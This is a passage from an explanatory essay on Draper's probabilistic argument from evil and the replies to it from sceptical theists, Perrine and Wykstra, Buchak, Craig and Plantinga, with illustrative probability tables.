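Howard-Snyder calls this his minor worry. His major one is that we can think of reasons God might have for permitting useful pain and pleasure. For example, God might permit pleasure simply because it is good. Draper wants to set such stories aside until later in the argument, but we need similar stories to see that useful pain is compatible with indifference. This objection seems weaker to me than the one about Pat, because theism can be compatible with D1 without making D1 probable.

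A fair lottery is compatible with Mary winning three times in a row.

On D2, Howard-Snyder replies that God may have other reasons for animal pain, unconnected with moral choice. He argues that we could at most expect God to allow animals somewhat less pain than people, and that nobody knows whether animals do feel less. On D3, he points out that pain could have both a biological explanation and a moral purpose. He also doubts that anyone can tell how happy animals should be if God exists, or whether they are less happy than that. For example, he cannot tell how much gratuitous pleasure his own cats enjoy. He adds that God might make people happy in a later life.

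His remaining replies concern the missing connection between pain and moral goods. People have probably discovered new kinds of value over the millennia, so there may be more to discover. Good wines and violin concertos are also more complex than inferior ones, and the greatest goods may be too complex for us to grasp. If so, we should not expect to see why God permits a particular horror, and our failure to see why is little evidence against theism.

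### Can we know what God would do?

This last reply belongs to *sceptical theism*, the view that human ignorance undermines arguments from evil. Sceptical theists developed it mainly in response to William Rowe, who argued in 1979 that no good could justify the suffering of a fawn dying slowly in a forest fire. They answered that our failure to see a justifying good is no reason to think there isn't one.

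Draper's argument compares likelihoods, so it does not depend on that inference. Some sceptical theists, including Peter van Inwagen, therefore claim that nobody can say how probable the world's suffering is on theism. In their view, this likelihood is *inscrutable*, so premise 3 is unsupported.

Climenhaga argues in *If We Can't Tell What Theism Predicts* that this reply leads to agnosticism. Suppose theism and indifference start out equally probable, and D has a probability of 0.2 on indifference (an invented figure). If D's probability on theism could be anything from 0 to 1, then after we take D into account, theism's share of the two hypotheses' combined probability could be anything from 0 to 0.83. A theist who accepts that range cannot claim that theism is probable, however good the other evidence is, because calculating its probability on the total evidence requires the same unknown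 likelihood.

Sceptical theists might narrow their claim and say that only the likelihoods of individual evils, such as the fawn's death, are inscrutable. Simek (2025) argues in *The Limits of Skeptical Theism* that this fails, because if the likelihoods of the parts are inscrutable, so is the likelihood of the whole. The rules of probability partly support his argument. The whole collection of evils includes the fawn's death, so it cannot be more probable than that death. Anyone who can say that the collection has a probability of at least 0.01 on theism must therefore say the same of the fawn's death, so its likelihood is not completely unknown.

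Not knowing whether theism predicts the data doesn't help the atheist either. The philosopher Trent Dougherty proposed an argument in which the two hypotheses have equal priors, and we know that indifference predicts the data but don't know whether theism does. He concluded that the data confirm indifference and not theism. Howard-Snyder (2014), in *How not to render an explanatory version of the evidential argument*, replies that we can conclude only that we don't know whether the data confirm theism.

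Draper replies to sceptical theists that God is as likely to have unknown reasons for preventing suffering as for permitting it. If he is right, unknown reasons do not change his comparison. A thoroughgoing sceptic would refuse to make this judgement about probabilities, but Climenhaga's argument gives a theist a strong motive to make some judgement of that kind.

### Versions of theism

A less drastic reply is to find a version of theism that makes the suffering unsurprising. Perrine and Wykstra, in *Skeptical Theism, Abductive Atheology, and Theory Versioning*, illustrate how this can go wrong. Wykstra, a Protestant, spends a sabbatical at a Catholic university and sometimes goes to Mass. A student takes him for a Catholic, then learns that he takes communion every Sunday in a Christian Reformed church. The student could save the hypothesis by supposing that the Vatican has secretly sent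 Wykstra to divide the Reformed Church. This would fully explain why he takes communion there, but it is much less probable to begin with than the simple hypothesis that he is Catholic.

The same goes for a Christian who says that Draper's argument concerns only generic theism and that Christian doctrine already includes suffering. Suffering may be likely given that doctrine, but the doctrine entails theism and so cannot be more probable than theism. If Draper has shown that theism is probably false, then Christian theism is probably false too.

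Draper accepts that a doctrine could help theism if it was very probable given theism and also made D much more probable. He offers life after death as a candidate but does not expect it to succeed. Perrine and Wykstra point out that he asks for more than the theist needs, because a doctrine that is very probable given theism only has to make D about as probable as the hypothesis of indifference does.

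We can use the rule for averaging over versions to calculate how much of theism's prior probability such a version must have. Suppose D is as probable on this version as on indifference, and 200 times less probable on every other version of theism.

| Share of theism's prior held by the helpful version | Ratio for D in favour of indifference |
|---|---|
| 1% | 67 |
| 10% | 9.6 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1.1 |

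A helpful version with a tenth of theism's prior is therefore enough to reduce 200 to less than 10. Perrine and Wykstra conclude that Draper must show that no helpful version has a large share of that prior. This demand is fair, since premise 3 is about the average over all versions of theism.

They propose a moderate sceptical theism, on which we know some of the goods God values but often cannot see how they bear on particular cases of suffering. To show how a theist might arrive at this view, they adapt Draper's story about two long-lived aliens, Natty, a naturalist, and Theo, a theist, who watch life evolve on earth. By the time the first sentient animals appear, both have seen how few plants flourish. Natty expects animals to do no better. Theo is less sure, because God might take more care of creatures that can suffer. Natty turns out to be right, and Draper thinks the same would happen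 at one stage after another.

In Perrine and Wykstra's sequel, Theo begins as a naive theist who thinks he can easily tell what God would do. After his predictions fail, he moves most of theism's probability to moderate sceptical theism, and from then on he predicts about as well as Natty.

In *Learning not to be Naïve*, Buchak tests this reasoning with an urn example from Draper. Somebody draws a ball from one of four equally probable urns. In urns 1, 3 and 4, 90% of the balls are yellow, but in urn 2 only 0.3% are. One theory says the ball came from urn 1 or 2, and its rival says it came from urn 3 or 4. The ball turns out to be yellow.

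| | Before the draw | After a yellow ball |
|---|---|---|
| Urn 1 or 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Urn 3 or 4 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Urn 1, if it was urn 1 or 2 | 0.50 | 0.997 |

A supporter of "urn 1 or 2" should now be almost certain of urn 1, and urn 1 predicts yellow balls as well as the rival does. The draw still favours the rival by 2 to 1, because half of the probability of "urn 1 or 2" was on urn 2. Likewise, Theo's improved theism does not cancel the evidence from naive theism's failed predictions.

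Buchak adds that ruling out one version of a theory doesn't always lower the theory's probability. Suppose you think your friend is as likely to be in town as away. If you look for him at the concert hall and he isn't there, you should become more confident that he is away. But if you learn that he hates Starbucks, you can rule out its cafés without gaining any reason to think he is away. She leaves open which case is more like the failure of naive theism.

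Theo's story is more like the search of the concert hall, since he gives up naive theism because of the very facts that Draper counts as evidence. Perrine and Wykstra's best example has a different structure. Two imaginary physicists disagree about whether matter is continuous or made of grains. People have always managed to cut matter more finely, which seems to favour continuity. Then someone measures a film of oil about a billionth of a metre thick, so any grains must be far too small to cut. The oil is separate evidence about the size of the grains, and it shows that the cutting never favoured continuity. A theist with independent grounds for moderate sceptical theism could likewise give it a large share of the prior *before* counting the suffering.

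### The other evidence

William Lane Craig, a philosopher and Christian apologist, disputes the assumption of equal priors. He thinks other arguments for God make theism much more probable than its rival before anyone considers suffering. The Secular Frontier's *Draft* (2019) replies by distinguishing prior from intrinsic probability. Premise 2 is about intrinsic probability, which takes no evidence into account, so Craig's arguments cannot refute it. Jeff Lowder, who defends Draper, concludes that Craig's points have no force against the argument.

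That is right about the premise, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Craig's arguments belong to the other evidence, which Draper's conclusion holds equal. They therefore can't refute his conclusion that, other evidence held equal, theism is probably false. But if they are strong enough, they can still make theism more probable overall than the hypothesis of indifference.

In a later version of the argument, Draper therefore replaced the phrase "held equal" with a further premise, that theism has no advantages large enough to offset the other premises. Perrine and Wykstra think he has yet to defend this premise fully. He sketches reasons for doubting that theism gains enough support from natural theology, meaning arguments for God from facts about the world, or from the *sensus divinitatis*, an inborn awareness of God that Calvinists believe in.

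The evidence against theism is harder to offset than it may appear, because much of the evidence offered for a creator does not bear on the creator's character. If an argument from the existence of the universe succeeds, it may support an indifferent creator as well as a loving one, in which case it does little to separate theism from the hypothesis of indifference. Sceptical theists have an extra difficulty with fine-tuning, because if nobody can tell whether God would permit suffering, it is not obvious how anyone can tell that he would want a universe with life.

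Draper has also identified a common mistake in arguments for theism, the *fallacy of understated evidence* (The Secular Frontier, *Paul Draper, the Fallacy of Understated Evidence, Theism, and Naturalism*, 2011). People commit it when they correctly identify a general fact that favours theism but ignore more specific facts about the same topic that favour naturalism given the general fact.

One of his examples is consciousness. We can grant that conscious beings are more probable if God exists, because God might want there to be other minds. We also know that conscious minds depend closely on brains, so a blow to the head or a drug can alter them. Given that conscious minds exist, this dependence is more probable on naturalism than on theism. If consciousness favoured theism by 20 to 1 and its dependence on the brain favoured naturalism by 50 to 1 (both figures are invented), the two together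 would favour naturalism by 2.5 to 1.

Religious experience may also favour theism, since some people seem to perceive God. But many people who seek such experiences never have them, and those who do tend to describe them in terms of a religion they already know. Draper thinks these details favour naturalism.

Critics can make the same charge against Draper. People take pleasure in beauty, and a good God might well want them to, though this pleasure seems to do little for their survival. Draper agrees that some facts of this kind may fit theism better, but in the later version he counts them among the possible offsetting evidence. Perrine and Wykstra remark that this risks making the claim about pain and pleasure trivial, since naturalism will obviously do better on a list that leaves out the facts that fit it badly. They also complain that he offers a paragraph or two of generalisations,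 when a proper survey of good and evil would fill an encyclopedia.

Moving a fact from D to R does not change the posterior odds. If the enjoyment of beauty favours theism by 5 to 1 given the other facts, it reduces the 200 to 40 whether it is in D or R. Draper therefore avoids the fallacy if he counts beauty in either place. Someone who stops at "other evidence held equal" has not yet counted it, so they should not report the 200 as the result of everything we know about pain and pleasure.

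Alvin Plantinga raises a different kind of objection to a related argument, in which Draper compares theism with naturalism and uses evolution as well as suffering as evidence. Draper claims there that naturalism is more plausible than theism, partly because it has a smaller scope. Plantinga (2007) challenges this claim in *Objections to Draper's Argument from Evil*. Draper defends it but calls it "overkill", since strong evidence for naturalism would be enough even if the two hypotheses started out equally plausible.

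Plantinga also argues that if theism is true, Draper's premises, even if correct, are probably no problem for most theists. On his view, people can know that God exists without inferring it from evidence, much as they know what they had for breakfast. A person with such knowledge could admit that suffering is improbable on theism and go on believing. Draper answers that Plantinga has not shown this, and that an argument can be important without making most theists irrational. This is a good reply for readers who do not already believe they have such knowledge. Readers who do will count that knowledge as further evidence, and Draper's argument gives them no reason to set it aside.

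### Which disagreements can reverse the verdict?

The table applies the three-factor formula to several of these positions. Every number is invented, and each ratio is for indifference against theism.

| Position | Intrinsic odds | Remaining evidence | Pain and pleasure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other evidence held equal | 1 | 1 | 200 | 200 to 1 for indifference |
| D differs only slightly in probability | 1 | 1 | 1.13 | 1.13 to 1 for indifference |
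| A helpful version has half of theism's prior | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 to 1 for indifference |
| Theism is much simpler | 1/50 | 1 | 200 | 4 to 1 for indifference |
| Other arguments strongly favour theism | 1 | 1/1,000 | 200 | 5 to 1 for theism |
| Moderate concessions on everything | 1/3 | 1/4 | 10 | 1.2 to 1 for theism |

Objections to the likelihoods can put theism ahead by themselves only if they show that D is *more* probable on theism than on indifference. But they can make indifference's lead so small that it hardly matters. At 200 to 1, theism's probability is at most 0.5 per cent, but at 1.13 to 1 the limit is 47 per cent, which Howard-Snyder would regard as a case for agnosticism. With a lead that small, almost any other evidence for God would reverse the result.

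Craig's objection can reverse the verdict even if Draper is right about pain and pleasure, provided the other evidence favours theism by more than 200 to 1. The last row shows that less extreme assumptions can also favour theism. A theist who thinks theism is intrinsically three times as probable as the hypothesis of indifference, finds the other evidence modestly favourable and gives a tenth of theism's prior to a helpful version will find theism slightly more probable overall.

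Experiments might narrow one of these disagreements. *Experimental Philosophy and the Problem of Evil* (Church et al., 2025) discusses empirical work on Draper's formulation. Such work can show how many people share a judgement about what God would do, but a widely shared judgement could still be wrong.

In *Atheism and the Problem of Evil*, Draper (2025) argues that theism is very probably false all things considered. He no longer relies on holding the other evidence equal, and examines the ontological, cosmological and fine-tuning arguments as well as religious experience. He now compares theism with two rivals. He argues that a form of deism is no less plausible than theism and fits the data much better, and that a naturalistic hypothesis he calls "anaxiarchism" fits the data at least as well as theism and is much more plausible.

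Deism is a well-chosen rival because deists also believe in a creator. Evidence that the universe had a creator should therefore favor theism over deism less than it favors theism over naturalism. The remaining evidence is then more evenly balanced, and Craig would need arguments that specifically support a loving creator. The comparison with anaxiarchism depends instead on the prior odds, so a philosopher who shares Swinburne's view that theism is very simple will probably reject it. Draper also argues that adding doctrines to theism does not help. Draper's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists a further reply to his critics among his work in progress.
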